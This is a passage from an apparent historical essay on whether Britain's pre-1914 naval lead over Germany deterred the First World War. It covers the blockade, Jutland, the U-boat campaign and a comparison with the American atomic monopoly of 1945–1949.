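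Moltke's only plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain, Prussia and three other powers had guaranteed in 1839. On 31 July Grey asked France and Germany whether they would respect that neutrality. France said yes, but Jagow replied that he doubted Germany could answer without revealing part of its campaign plan. On 1 August Grey told Lichnowsky that this reply was "a matter of very great regret" because of the feeling in Britain about Belgium, according to Grey's telegram in *A Popular History of The Great War*.

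German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August. According to *Sir E. Goschen's Dispatch*, Goschen told Jagow that Britain would act to uphold Belgian neutrality unless Germany promised by midnight to stop its advance. Jagow had already told him that drawing back was impossible. Britain declared war that night.

### A quarrel that ships could not settle

The British fleet could not stop Austrian troops from crossing the Danube into Serbia or Russian troops from crossing into Austria-Hungary, and Grey did not try to use it for that purpose. He told the French ambassador on 29 July that Britain would not feel called on to take part even if Austria-Hungary and Russia fought each other, because it had always tried to avoid a war over a Balkan question. Britain threatened to intervene only if the fighting spread to France. By that day, Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary, which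 was already at war with Serbia.

The Balkan Wars of 1912–1913 support this explanation. They too set Austria-Hungary against Serbia and Russia, and Britain had much the same lead at sea. No general war followed, partly because Germany held Austria-Hungary back. In 1914 Germany urged it on. The number of battleships does not explain this change in policy, which came from Berlin and Vienna.

One objection is that the naval race helped to decide who would side with whom. If the German fleet drove Britain towards France and Russia, it also left Germany with Austria-Hungary as its only dependable ally. A German government with more allies might have been more willing to risk losing Austria-Hungary's friendship. This objection has some merit, but Germany had been allied to Austria-Hungary since 1879, and France to Russia since 1894, before Tirpitz's first Navy Law was passed. A quarrel between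 Austria-Hungary and Russia could have pulled in Germany and France without any naval race.

### The Russian army in 1917

German generals worried more about the armies of France and Russia than about the British fleet. France lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, which raised its peacetime army to 850,000 men. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan. Its army did not grow between 1911 and 1913, but its spending on weapons and equipment did. Brose gives these figures for the four main armies:

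| | Men in peacetime, 1911 | Men in peacetime, 1913 or 1914 | Army spending, 1911 (£ million) | Army spending, 1913 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 594,000 | 850,000 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 | 58.1 | 75.8 |
| Germany | 613,000 | 811,000 | 46.9 | 78.3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,000 | 494,000 | 22.4 | 34.4 |

On these figures, Germany and Austria-Hungary were catching up with France and Russia. France and Russia together spent 42 per cent more on their armies in 1911, but only 6 per cent more in 1913. Their advantage in men also shrank, from about 2:1 to about 5:3.

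The generals were looking ahead, however. In June 1914 Russia adopted the Great Programme, which was to raise its peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. The army would then have 8,358 modern field guns, against the 6,004 that Germany had in 1914. Russia was also using French loans to build railways towards its western border. The railways may have worried the German staff even more than the extra men, because Moltke's plan relied on Russia needing several weeks to assemble its army. If Russia could do it much faster, Germany would not have time to beat France first.

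Moltke wanted to respond by enlarging the German army again, but by May 1914 it was clear that he would not get the increase. The left in the Reichstag would accept no more taxes on consumption, and the right was still protesting against the taxes on wealth that had paid for the army bill of 1913.

Moltke had called for an early war before. On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser summoned him, Tirpitz and two other admirals to his palace in Berlin for a meeting that historians later named the War Council. Haldane had just told Lichnowsky that Britain would come to France's aid if Germany attacked it. Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who attended, recorded the discussion in his diary. Moltke thought war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half. It needed that long to finish widening the Kiel Canal and to complete a submarine base on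 the island of Heligoland. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would only get worse.

Some historians, notably John Röhl, treat the meeting as a rehearsal for July 1914, or even as the moment when Germany chose its date, because the widened canal opened in June 1914. Müller thought it had achieved almost nothing. Bethmann Hollweg was not there, and he later stopped the new naval bill that the Kaiser had asked for. The diary is better evidence of what each service wanted than of a decision. In 1912 the admirals, who had lost the naval race, asked for a delay, while the general wanted to fight.

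Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg used the same argument during the July Crisis. Brose, drawing on research by the historian Annika Mombauer, cites a report by the military attaché of Saxony, one of the German states. Moltke told the attaché that Germany would never again find so favourable a situation, with neither the French nor the Russian expansion complete. After the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted that "in a way it was a preventative war". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later.

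This evidence shows that German leaders were afraid more clearly than it shows that they intended war. Bethmann Hollweg gave his account after Germany had lost, when it suited him to blame military advice. Moltke had wanted an early war since before 1914, so his wish alone cannot explain why war came that summer and not in 1912. It better explains why nobody in Berlin tried very hard to stop a crisis that might end in war with Russia.

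### The plan for a short war

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to beat them one at a time. Most of the army would go west, pass through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks. It would then return by rail to fight the Russians. In 1913 the General Staff stopped updating its alternative plan for a campaign mainly in the east, so by 1914 a war with Russia meant an immediate attack on France.

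A fleet takes a long time to affect such a war. A blockade reduces imports month by month, and a country with stocks of food and raw materials can go without imports for a while. If Germany could beat France in six weeks, a blockade would hardly have begun to cause shortages by then. The British army could act sooner, but Britain had only about six divisions to send, while Germany was deploying about seventy in the west.

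In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), Stephen Van Evera argues that the belief in quick victories was a principal cause of the war. He says that soldiers across Europe glorified the attack, and that politicians and the public came to share their belief that the attacker had the advantage. This made waiting look dangerous and an early attack look promising. Fearon accepts part of this argument, but he points out that the same governments had lived in peace for years with the same weapons, and that in July 1914 their leaders did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks the supposed advantage of striking first left less room for a settlement but did not rule one out.

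Moltke himself was not confident of a short war. In 1906 he had warned the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle. He changed the plan he had inherited so that German troops would no longer march through the Netherlands. He wrote in 1911 that Germany would need a neutral Netherlands as a "windpipe" for its trade in a long war. In the navy, Tirpitz's chief aide, Eduard von Capelle, concluded in May 1914 that a distant British blockade would force Germany to stake everything on attack.

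German leaders had thought about the blockade, and at least some of them took it seriously. They tried to win before it had much effect. They had no good plan for what to do if that failed, but the risk did not deter them from going to war.

### Why Germany doubted that Britain would fight

Relations between Britain and Germany improved after 1912. The two governments cooperated in containing the Balkan Wars. By the summer of 1914 they had drafted agreements on the railway that Germany was building to Baghdad and on the future of Portugal's African colonies. A British squadron was visiting Kiel when news arrived that Archduke Franz Ferdinand had been assassinated in Sarajevo.

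The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in *Détente and Deterrence* (1986), argues that this détente, or easing of tension, made war more likely. It encouraged Bethmann Hollweg to hope that Britain would stay neutral, and Grey to expect that Germany would restrain Austria-Hungary as it had in the Balkan Wars, so Grey was slow to threaten. If Lynn-Jones is right, Britain's victory in the naval race did some harm, because the slower pace of German building had helped calm relations. Maurer is more doubtful about how far relations had improved, and asks why restraint in shipbuilding did not lead to something better. The two views are largely compatible, since the tone had changed but the governments had not settled what Britain would do if Germany attacked France, the question that had wrecked Haldane's mission.

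In the spring of 1914, however, Britain agreed to discuss naval cooperation with Russia, and a spy in the Russian embassy in London kept Berlin informed. In June Grey told the House of Commons that Britain had made no agreement that would limit its freedom to decide on war. This was true, but he did not mention the talks, and the Germans noticed. A dispatch of 9 July, which BottsGreys (2004) posted on the Great War Forum, shows Grey trying to reassure Lichnowsky. He admitted to military and naval conversations with France and Russia since 1906, but insisted that the governments remained free to act as they chose.

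The talks probably made Bethmann Hollweg trust Grey less. They also gave him a reason to think that Britain was more likely to stay out in 1914 than a few years later, when it might have a real naval agreement with Russia. By that reasoning, Germany's position at sea would get worse with time too.

Grey was vague partly because he could not make a firm promise. The Cabinet was divided, and he did not believe that the public would or should support a war over Serbia. On 24 July the Russian foreign minister asked Britain to declare its solidarity with Russia and France, and the British ambassador gave him no hope that it would. *A Popular History of The Great War* notes that even on 30 July Britain refused to give the French ambassador a definite promise to fight. The same day the French president told the British that Germany would change course at once if Britain announced that it would help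 France.

An early threat carried risks too. The British ambassador in St Petersburg thought it would offend German pride and stiffen Berlin's attitude. It might also have made Russia and France less willing to compromise. German writers complained of this during the war, arguing that when Grey told the French ambassador on 29 July about the warning he was about to give Lichnowsky, France could be sure of British help.

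Fearon explains why Berlin would have been hard to convince with words alone. A state will say it will fight whether it means to or is bluffing. A threat becomes believable when it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not make. Fearon lists five common ways to make a threat believable: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making promises at home that a leader would be punished for breaking. Bethmann Hollweg reasoned similarly on 26 July, when he told his assistant that Britain and France might back Russia only because they took German threats for "a bluff which they answer with a counterbluff".

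Britain had built weapons on an enormous scale, but it needed most of its battleships to protect itself and would have wanted them whether or not it cared what happened to France. Berlin could tell from the fleet that Britain would fight to keep control of the sea, but could tell much less about whether it would fight over a German attack on France. An alliance treaty or a British garrison in northern France would have been better evidence of that. In the last days of July the Admiralty kept its main fleet together at Portland instead of letting it disperse after exercises. Grey told the Russian ambassador that this ought to correct any impression that Britain would stand aside, but keeping the fleet together took little effort and committed Britain to nothing.

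German leaders had still received many warnings. Haldane had given a plain one in December 1912, which the Kaiser had welcomed as a clarification, and Lichnowsky kept repeating it. Grey wrote on 31 July that the German government did not expect British neutrality. Moltke's staff had long assumed that British troops would fight beside the French. The doubt about Britain therefore mattered more to Bethmann Hollweg than to the generals. His telegrams to Vienna on the night of 29 July suggest that an equally firm warning a week earlier might have changed his policy. It is much less certain that it would have changed Austria-Hungary's or Russia's.

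### How sea power drew Britain in

Britain's naval position was also one of its reasons for going to war. Grey had said in 1911, "What really determines the foreign policy of this country is sea power". Under the arrangements of 1912, France had put its modern battleships in the Mediterranean, which left its northern coast exposed. On 2 August 1914, two days before the invasion of Belgium, the Cabinet promised to stop the German fleet from attacking that coast or French shipping.

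Brose argues that Britain's fear for its sea power decided its policy. If Britain had stayed neutral, the Triple Alliance and Turkey could have had 31 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, against only four in the French and Russian navies. If Germany had then beaten both countries, it would have had the continent's resources and would no longer have needed to spend three times as much on its army as on its navy. Britain had won the race largely because Germany had strong enemies on land, so its lead was safe only as long as those enemies survived.

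Not everyone in the Cabinet was concerned with naval security. Several ministers were ready to resign rather than go to war for the sake of France, and the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of them and most of the public to support war. But Belgium also mattered to Britain's naval security, because it lies just across the sea from England, and British governments had long wanted to keep a strong power out of its ports.

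Britain's desire for a wider naval lead also helped make an enemy of Turkey. In early August the Admiralty seized two dreadnoughts that British yards had built for Turkey, just before their Turkish crews could sail them home. Turkey had been negotiating an alliance with Germany, but most of its leaders wanted protection from Russia and did not want to fight Britain. The navy minister, Cemal Pasha, first demanded the £5 million the ships had cost, and then the ships themselves. Germany gave Turkey the battlecruiser Goeben and the light cruiser Breslau to replace them. At the end of October those two ships shelled Russia's Black Sea coast and brought Turkey into the war. Brose thinks the seizure made it all but certain that Turkey would side with Germany if it entered the war at all.

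### The commitment problem

Fearon asks why states fight at all, since war destroys lives and wealth and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 and that the first would win a war with probability *p*. War would do damage worth *c* to the first state and *d* to the second. The first can expect *p* − *c* from fighting, and the second 1 − *p* − *d*. Any division that gives the first state more than *p* − *c* and less than *p* + *d* therefore leaves both better off than war.

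He finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree on such a division. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. This fits the doubts about Russia and Britain in July 1914. The other is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. The weakening state can then start a preventive war to avoid the settlement it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

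The following numbers are invented to illustrate how this works. Nobody in Berlin calculated this way, and nobody can measure the true values. Suppose that Germany has a 0.6 chance of beating France and Russia in 1914, but that this will fall to 0.3 by 1917. Suppose also that fighting would inflict losses on each side worth 0.1 of the stake.

If Germany fights in 1914, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it waits until 1917, France and Russia can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so they will reject any settlement that gives them less. That leaves Germany with at most 0.4, so it does better by fighting in 1914.

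Both sides would still be better off than in a war if France and Russia gave Germany 0.6 for good and kept 0.4, since France and Russia can expect only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war in 1914. But by 1917 France and Russia could get at least 0.6 by threatening to fight, and no court could hold them to an earlier promise. Germany knows this in 1914, so the promise is worth little to it.

The size of the decline matters. Here Germany's chance of winning falls by 0.3, which is more than the combined cost of the war, 0.2. If that chance fell only to 0.45, Germany could hope for up to 0.55 in a later settlement and might do better by waiting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that much the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies the three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon describes.

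Now suppose that British entry would reduce Germany's payoff from fighting by a further 0.2, and that German leaders think Britain will enter with probability *q*. The expected value of fighting in 1914 falls to 0.5 − 0.2*q*. This is less than 0.4, the most Germany can get by waiting, only if *q* is greater than one half. If German leaders put the chance of British entry at 40 per cent, fighting is still worth 0.42, so the threat of British entry does not deter them.

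An expectation of a short war weakens the threat further, because it reduces the damage that Germany expects from a blockade:

| Expected cost to Germany of British entry | Probability of entry needed to deter Germany |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | More than 25 per cent |
| 0.2 | More than 50 per cent |
| 0.15 | More than 67 per cent |
| 0.1 | Even certain entry makes fighting only as good as waiting |
| 0.05 | No probability is high enough |

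More British battleships could raise the expected cost, but only if Germany thought the war would last long enough for them to matter. They did little to make British entry more likely. The example also makes deterrence easier by assuming that Germany would get the best possible settlement in 1917. If France and Russia used their full advantage, Germany would get only 0.2, the same as it could expect from fighting then. Germany would then choose to fight in 1914 even if British entry were certain and cost it 0.2, because fighting would still be worth 0.3.

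In 1914, influence in the Balkans was probably what was at stake. A stronger Russia could have supported the Slavs there more boldly without ever attacking Germany, and this might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but that the promise was not worth making because it would plainly have been unenforceable. Russia could in principle have slowed its armament instead, which is one way a rising state can avoid attack in Fearon's model, but this would have left it weak beside Germany, which had just expanded its army.

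Fearon thinks that the fear of decline made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that misjudgements about Russia and Britain were also needed to bring it about. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, which they would not have done if they had simply decided to fight before 1917. The model also treats Germany as a single actor with one estimate of its chances. That estimate came largely from Moltke's staff, who wanted a bigger army and so had reason to exaggerate the danger from Russia. If they did, Germany went to war to avoid a decline that might never have come.

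### Whether losing the naval race made war likelier

Bönker thinks the outcome of the naval race contributed to the war by feeding a panic among German elites. He calls this panic "a necessary condition" for the risks Germany took in July 1914.

Opinion in the German navy partly supports him. Tirpitz had asked for more time in December 1912, but by the following autumn he was talking of risking war. Germany's position at sea looked likely to get even worse. France and Russia had started building dreadnoughts late, but by Brose's count they and Britain would together have 57 by 1916–1917, against 44 for the Triple Alliance. Naval staffs in Austria-Hungary and Italy also thought their chances in the Mediterranean would be best in 1914 or 1915, before France finished its new ships.

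History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes a clearer case of a country striking early because it was losing an arms race. By 1939 Hitler had accepted that his rivals had more resources and that he could not win the race, so he attacked Poland and risked a general war while Germany was still ahead in some respects. The German navy of 1914 is a poor parallel, because it was not ahead and had no prospect of winning a naval war by starting one early. The comparison works better for the German army, which was still strong but expected to be overtaken.

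The term "necessary condition" therefore seems too strong. When Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg explained in private why war should come soon, they talked about Russian troops. A Germany that had never built a large fleet could easily have been just as frightened of the Russian programme. It might even have been more confident in 1914, because Britain would have had less reason to join its enemies.

Losing the naval race may have mattered more because it freed money for Germany's army. Once Germany gave priority to its army, France and Russia had to respond, and Brose attributes their expansion partly to the rapid rise in spending by Germany and its allies. The competition moved from sea to land, where, unlike at sea, a German defeat would mean invasion. But the Balkan Wars would probably have pushed Germany towards a larger army anyway, and French and Russian planners had their own reasons to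 rearm.

How much the British fleet could have done to prevent the war depends partly on who was responsible for it, which historians dispute. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the crisis to try. If so, they knowingly accepted the risk of British entry, and a still larger fleet would probably have made little difference. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility more widely and shows governments misreading one another. That makes Grey's vagueness more important, along with what Britain might have done to make its intentions clear. Samuel Williamson stresses Austria-Hungary's own decision to destroy Serbia, which British sea power could not have prevented.

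The evidence for German responsibility is strong, because Germany's blank cheque made Austria-Hungary's war possible and Germany stood by it until the night of 29 July. It is less clear that Germany wanted a war with Russia, France and Britain from the start. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have hoped for a quick success against Serbia, accepted a war with Russia and France if that failed, and kept hoping that Britain would stay out.

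## What the naval lead did for Britain during the war

British battleships helped Britain from the first week of the war, although they had not deterred Germany from going to war. The navy covered the army's crossing to France in August 1914 without losing a ship. German merchant shipping disappeared from the oceans, and no German army tried to land in Britain.

The best argument for winning the race is that Britain might otherwise have lost the war. If Germany had controlled the Channel and the North Sea, Britain could not have fed itself for long or kept an army in France. A commentary in The Conversation goes further, arguing that sea power won the war.

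### Control of the sea routes

Britain had about six divisions to send in 1914 and some sixty on the Western Front by 1917. They all went by ship, as did their shells, horses and much of their food. The main battle fleet, by then called the Grand Fleet, took little direct part in the crossings and spent most of the war at Scapa Flow in the Orkney Islands, hundreds of miles from the Channel. But if a German force had stayed in the Channel long enough to stop the traffic, the Grand Fleet could have cut it off from home.

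Germany lost the use of most of its merchant fleet almost at once. Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2020) reports that the Allies captured 245 of its roughly 1,500 ships, another 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. *Sea Power* (1914-1918-online, 2014) notes that by December 1914 the Allies could draw on Chilean nitrates, Argentine beef, Australian wheat and American factories, while Germany had lost direct access to all of them.

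German cruisers did some damage in the first months. Admiral Maximilian von Spee's squadron beat a weaker British force off Chile in November 1914. Britain then sent out two battlecruisers, which sank almost the whole squadron near the Falkland Islands on 8 December. By January 1915 Germany had sunk only 2 per cent of British merchant shipping.

That autumn also showed why Britain needed a margin. A mine sank the new battleship Audacious, three battlecruisers were away hunting Spee, and other ships were in dock for repairs. For a few weeks Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the Grand Fleet, had only a narrow lead over the German fleet. Without the four extra dreadnoughts Britain ordered in 1909, he might have had none. The lead did not protect the whole coast. In December German battlecruisers shelled Hartlepool, Scarborough and Whitby, killed more than a hundred people and got away.

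### How the distant blockade worked

Navies used to blockade a country by keeping warships just outside its harbours. Mines, submarines and coastal guns had made this too dangerous, so in 1913 the Admiralty decided to close the two exits from the North Sea instead. The Dover Patrol controlled the Channel, and the Tenth Cruiser Squadron watched the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. The squadron began with eight old cruisers and grew to about forty ships, mostly armed merchant vessels, which coped better with the winter weather. These ships could not have defeated German battleships, but the Grand Fleet was near enough to fight any that came out.

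The patrols sent suspect ships to Kirkwall in Orkney or another port, where customs officers checked their papers and cargo. A committee in London then decided whether to release the ship, unload part of its cargo or send the case to a prize court, which could confiscate the ship and its cargo. The navy could not search every vessel, so it relied on a large network of informants, consuls and clerks who tracked cargoes and buyers in neutral countries.

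Britain at first banned only goods for military use, and in March 1915 it set out with France to stop all German imports and exports. But Germany could still buy a great deal through its neutral neighbours. In roughly the first year of the war, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The Allies therefore pressed the neutrals to import no more than they had before the war. The Dutch also sold their own food to Germany and replaced it with imports, until Britain persuaded them to limit these sales in the autumn of 1916. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in private that Germany would have lost the war early that year without food from the neutrals.

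More battleships would not have closed this gap. Britain already had the ships to stop Dutch and Swedish trade altogether, but it did not want to push either country into the war on Germany's side. It also needed American goods and loans, and the American government disputed the legality of the blockade. The blockade became almost complete only after the United States joined the war.

### Hunger and the German war economy

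Estimates of how many German civilians died from hunger and related diseases range from 478,500 to 800,000. In December 1918 the German health office counted about 763,000 such deaths and blamed the blockade for all of them. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, gives an official figure of 730,000 and cites the historian Jay Winter's view that the blockade amounted to a war crime.

Kramer thinks the blockade caused only a small part of the shortage. He attributes more than half of the fall in food supplies to causes inside Germany and at most half of the rest to economic warfare, which implies that economic warfare caused less than a quarter of the total. A German commission estimated in 1914 that the country imported about a fifth of its calories, although some historians say it imported a third of its food. German harvests then shrank. The army took two-thirds of the men who worked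 on farms, along with many of the horses, and the area planted with wheat and potatoes fell by almost a third. Price controls encouraged farmers to hoard food or sell it illegally, so the cities went hungry while much of the countryside ate fairly well.

Kramer also argues that Germany lost its imports mainly by going to war with the countries that supplied them. His wheat figures do not fit this very well. In 1913 Russia and Canada supplied about a third of Germany's imported wheat, but the United States, which was neutral until April 1917, supplied about two-fifths. Americans would presumably have kept selling wheat to Germany if the British had let it through, though Germany would have struggled to pay for it. The fleet therefore probably caused more of the shortage than Kramer allows.

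Historians also disagree about how far the blockade decided the war. The commentary in The Conversation describes it as slowly strangling the German war effort, while Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, says only that it contributed to Germany's defeat. Kramer argues that the Allies won on the battlefield. Germans were better fed in 1918 than in the "turnip winter" of 1916–1917, when potatoes ran short, and he finds that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to end the war. He considers shortages of oil and industrial raw materials more important than hunger.

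These views are easier to reconcile if sea power did more than cut off Germany's food. Germany had imported 90 per cent of its oil, mostly from the United States, and the blockade kept most overseas oil out. The armies that beat Germany in 1918 needed American grain, munitions and troops, which could only come by sea. But soldiers had to hold the front until these arrived. If France had collapsed in September 1914, a blockade that took years to work could not have saved it.

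### Jutland

To break the blockade, the German fleet had to beat the Grand Fleet. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who took command of the German fleet in January 1916, knew that he was too weak for a full battle, so he hoped to trap and destroy part of the British fleet first. British codebreakers warned Jellicoe that the Germans were coming. On 31 May 1916 the fleets met off Jutland, in Denmark, with 37 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against 21 German ones. Scheer twice ran into the main British line, twice turned his whole fleet around under fire, and escaped during the night. The losses, according to 1914-1918-online's *Jutland, Battle of* (2016), were:

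| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Men killed | 6,094 | 2,551 |
| Battlecruisers | 3 | 1 |
| Older battleships | 0 | 1 |
| Armoured cruisers | 3 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 0 | 4 |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 8 | 5 |
| Total tonnage of ships lost | 113,000 | 62,300 |

Judged by losses alone, Germany was right to claim victory, but Britain could spare the ships it lost. Of the dreadnoughts and battlecruisers that fought, 34 British and 20 German ships survived, so Britain's advantage fell only from about 1.8:1 to 1.7:1. Many surviving German ships needed long repairs, while Jellicoe reported his fleet ready for sea again on the evening of 2 June, and the blockade continued.

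Jellicoe was cautious at Jutland because he could keep the blockade going without winning a battle. He avoided fighting at night, for which his fleet was poorly prepared. A defeat might have ended the blockade, and Churchill later wrote that Jellicoe was the only commander who could have lost the war "in an afternoon" (quoted in the commentary in The Conversation).

Scheer told the Kaiser that even the greatest success in a fleet battle "will not compel England to make peace", according to Weapons and Warfare. He was close to admitting that the battle fleet Germany had spent nearly twenty years building could not do its job. He asked for a submarine campaign against merchant ships instead.

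### The turn to submarines

The law of war at sea required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and make sure the crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection, and might find that the merchant ship was a British decoy with hidden guns. Under unrestricted submarine warfare, U-boats would attack without warning. Germany had first tried this in 1915, and that May a U-boat sank the liner Lusitania, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. Germany tried again in 1916, with orders to spare passenger liners. Both times it backed down after American protests.

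By the end of 1916, the war had lasted far longer than German generals had planned. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, notes that Germany's enemies had more people and wealth and that its army was running out of ideas. Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, offered one in a secret memorandum, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, promising that Britain would sue for peace within five months.

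Holtzendorff estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and fear to keep away another 1.2 million tons, two-fifths of the neutral shipping. Britain would lose 4.2 million tons in all, or 39 per cent of the total. Holtzendorff accepted that this might bring the United States into the war, but he thought American troops and money would make little difference. The Kaiser approved the plan on 9 January 1917, despite Bethmann Hollweg's doubts, and the campaign began on 1 February.

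U-boats sank 520,000 tons of shipping that month and 860,000 tons in April, the worst month of the war, according to the German figures in 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016). From February to June they sank almost 3.3 million tons, more than Holtzendorff had promised. Jellicoe, by then the professional head of the navy, warned the War Cabinet in April that "disaster is certain to follow" from its present policy. Britain's lead in battleships was of little direct use against submarines. The battle fleet made the problem worse, because it needed destroyers that could otherwise have escorted merchant ships.

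Britain nevertheless kept fighting. Herwig finds that Holtzendorff had counted ships without thinking enough about what they carried. Four ships a day could bring all the grain Britain needed, so the government gave grain priority over other cargoes. It also made farmers plough up about a million acres of grassland in 1917, and bakers mixed other flours with wheat. American credit paid for imports.

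In late April the navy began to organise merchant ships into convoys with warship escorts. A U-boat was much less likely to find a convoy than to find some of the same ships sailing separately, and if it did find one, it had to attack close to the escorts. Monthly losses fell to 472,000 tons by August. Kramer reports that 99.1 per cent of the 16,693 ships convoyed to or from Britain arrived safely. Herwig counts 393 losses among 95,000 ships convoyed across the Atlantic, or 0.4 per cent. *1917*, on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, gives losses of 0.2 per cent in convoy and 7 per cent for ships without escorts. These figures evidently cover different voyages, but convoy losses are below 1 per cent in all of them.

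The Grand Fleet did contribute indirectly by protecting the small escorts, which could fight off a submarine but not a German battlecruiser. The prewar battleship race also helped, though nobody in Britain had planned it that way, because Tirpitz had kept money away from submarines to protect his battleship programme. A German naval study in 1914 estimated that a campaign around Britain would need at least 222 U-boats. In February 1917 Germany had 111, and an average of only about 32 were on patrol at a time.

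The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, partly because of the submarine campaign and partly because Germany had offered Mexico an alliance. The US Navy provided more escorts, and the American government tightened the blockade by cutting off trade with the Netherlands. American troops were slow to arrive, as Holtzendorff had predicted, and only about 225,000 had reached France by the end of 1917. By the summer of 1918, however, they were landing at 10,000 a day, and U-boats could not stop them.

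### What the war cost Britain

Between 700,000 and 750,000 servicemen from Britain and Ireland died in the war, along with at least 200,000 from the rest of the empire. About 15,000 merchant seamen also died. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to about £7.4 billion in 1919.

At the pre-war prices of £1.75 million to £3 million each, 42 capital ships cost roughly £75 million to £125 million, less than a fiftieth of the increase in the debt. They probably made the difference between winning and losing, because Britain could hardly have stayed in the war with a hostile fleet controlling the waters around it. If so, they were well worth the money. But to win, Britain also needed the French and Russian armies, American supplies and, in 1917, a great many small escorts.

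The naval lead kept Britain from defeat but did not spare it from having to fight. Most of the dead were soldiers, whom the fleet could carry to France but could not protect once they were there. Before 1914, British strategy had relied mainly on economic pressure rather than a large army. Lord Kitchener, who became war minister in August 1914, persuaded the Cabinet to raise a mass army as well, and Britain fought the kind of continental war that its naval strategy was meant to avoid.

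The lead over Germany also did little to stop Britain from losing ground to other countries. By the end of the war, Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion, and the Americans were building a battle fleet to rival the British one.

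## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

From 1909 onwards Britain had about three capital ships for every two German ones. The United States had a far larger lead in atomic weapons, which it alone had from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The monopoly probably made the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, more careful about risking a war. It did not loosen his hold on eastern Europe, stop him from blockading Berlin or persuade him to give up his own bomb project.

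### Bombs and bombers

The official figures come from a table that the Department of Energy (1993) released after the Cold War. Scott Gartner gives higher figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Combined yield, megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
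| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official series is probably more reliable, because the department also lists the weapons it built and retired each year, and those figures are consistent with its totals. In both series, most of the growth during the monopoly came in its last two years.

Even these small numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. Early in 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. They all belonged to one group in New Mexico and would have had to fly to overseas bases before they could reach Soviet targets.

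Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force responsible for atomic bombing, was in poor shape. At the end of 1947, only two of its 11 groups were ready for operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*. In an April 1950 briefing, Strategic Air Command (1950) reported that half of its 512 bombers could carry atomic bombs, but by then the monopoly was over.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had a committee study what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than the United States had before 1949. In May 1949 the committee reported that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the Soviet Union, and that it might make its people more willing to fight.

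American planners therefore expected a long war. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the plan the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. The Chiefs assumed that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe despite the bombing. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa and later fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have imagined the war the same way.

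### Eastern Europe

When the war in Europe ended, Soviet troops held Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and eastern Germany. Over the next three years, Soviet-backed communist parties took full control of one country after another, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The United States objected but had no means of stopping them short of war.

Some American officials had hoped the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with, but the Soviet delegation was more stubborn at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. Holloway explains that Stalin feared the Americans would use the bomb to put pressure on him, and thought any concession would invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". According to Holloway, the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise.

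President Harry Truman never explicitly threatened to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, so events in eastern Europe do not show what a threat might have achieved. But Stalin would have had good reason to doubt such a threat. The United States was unlikely to destroy Moscow over who governed Poland, just as Britain was unlikely to go to war over Serbia in 1914.

### The Berlin blockade

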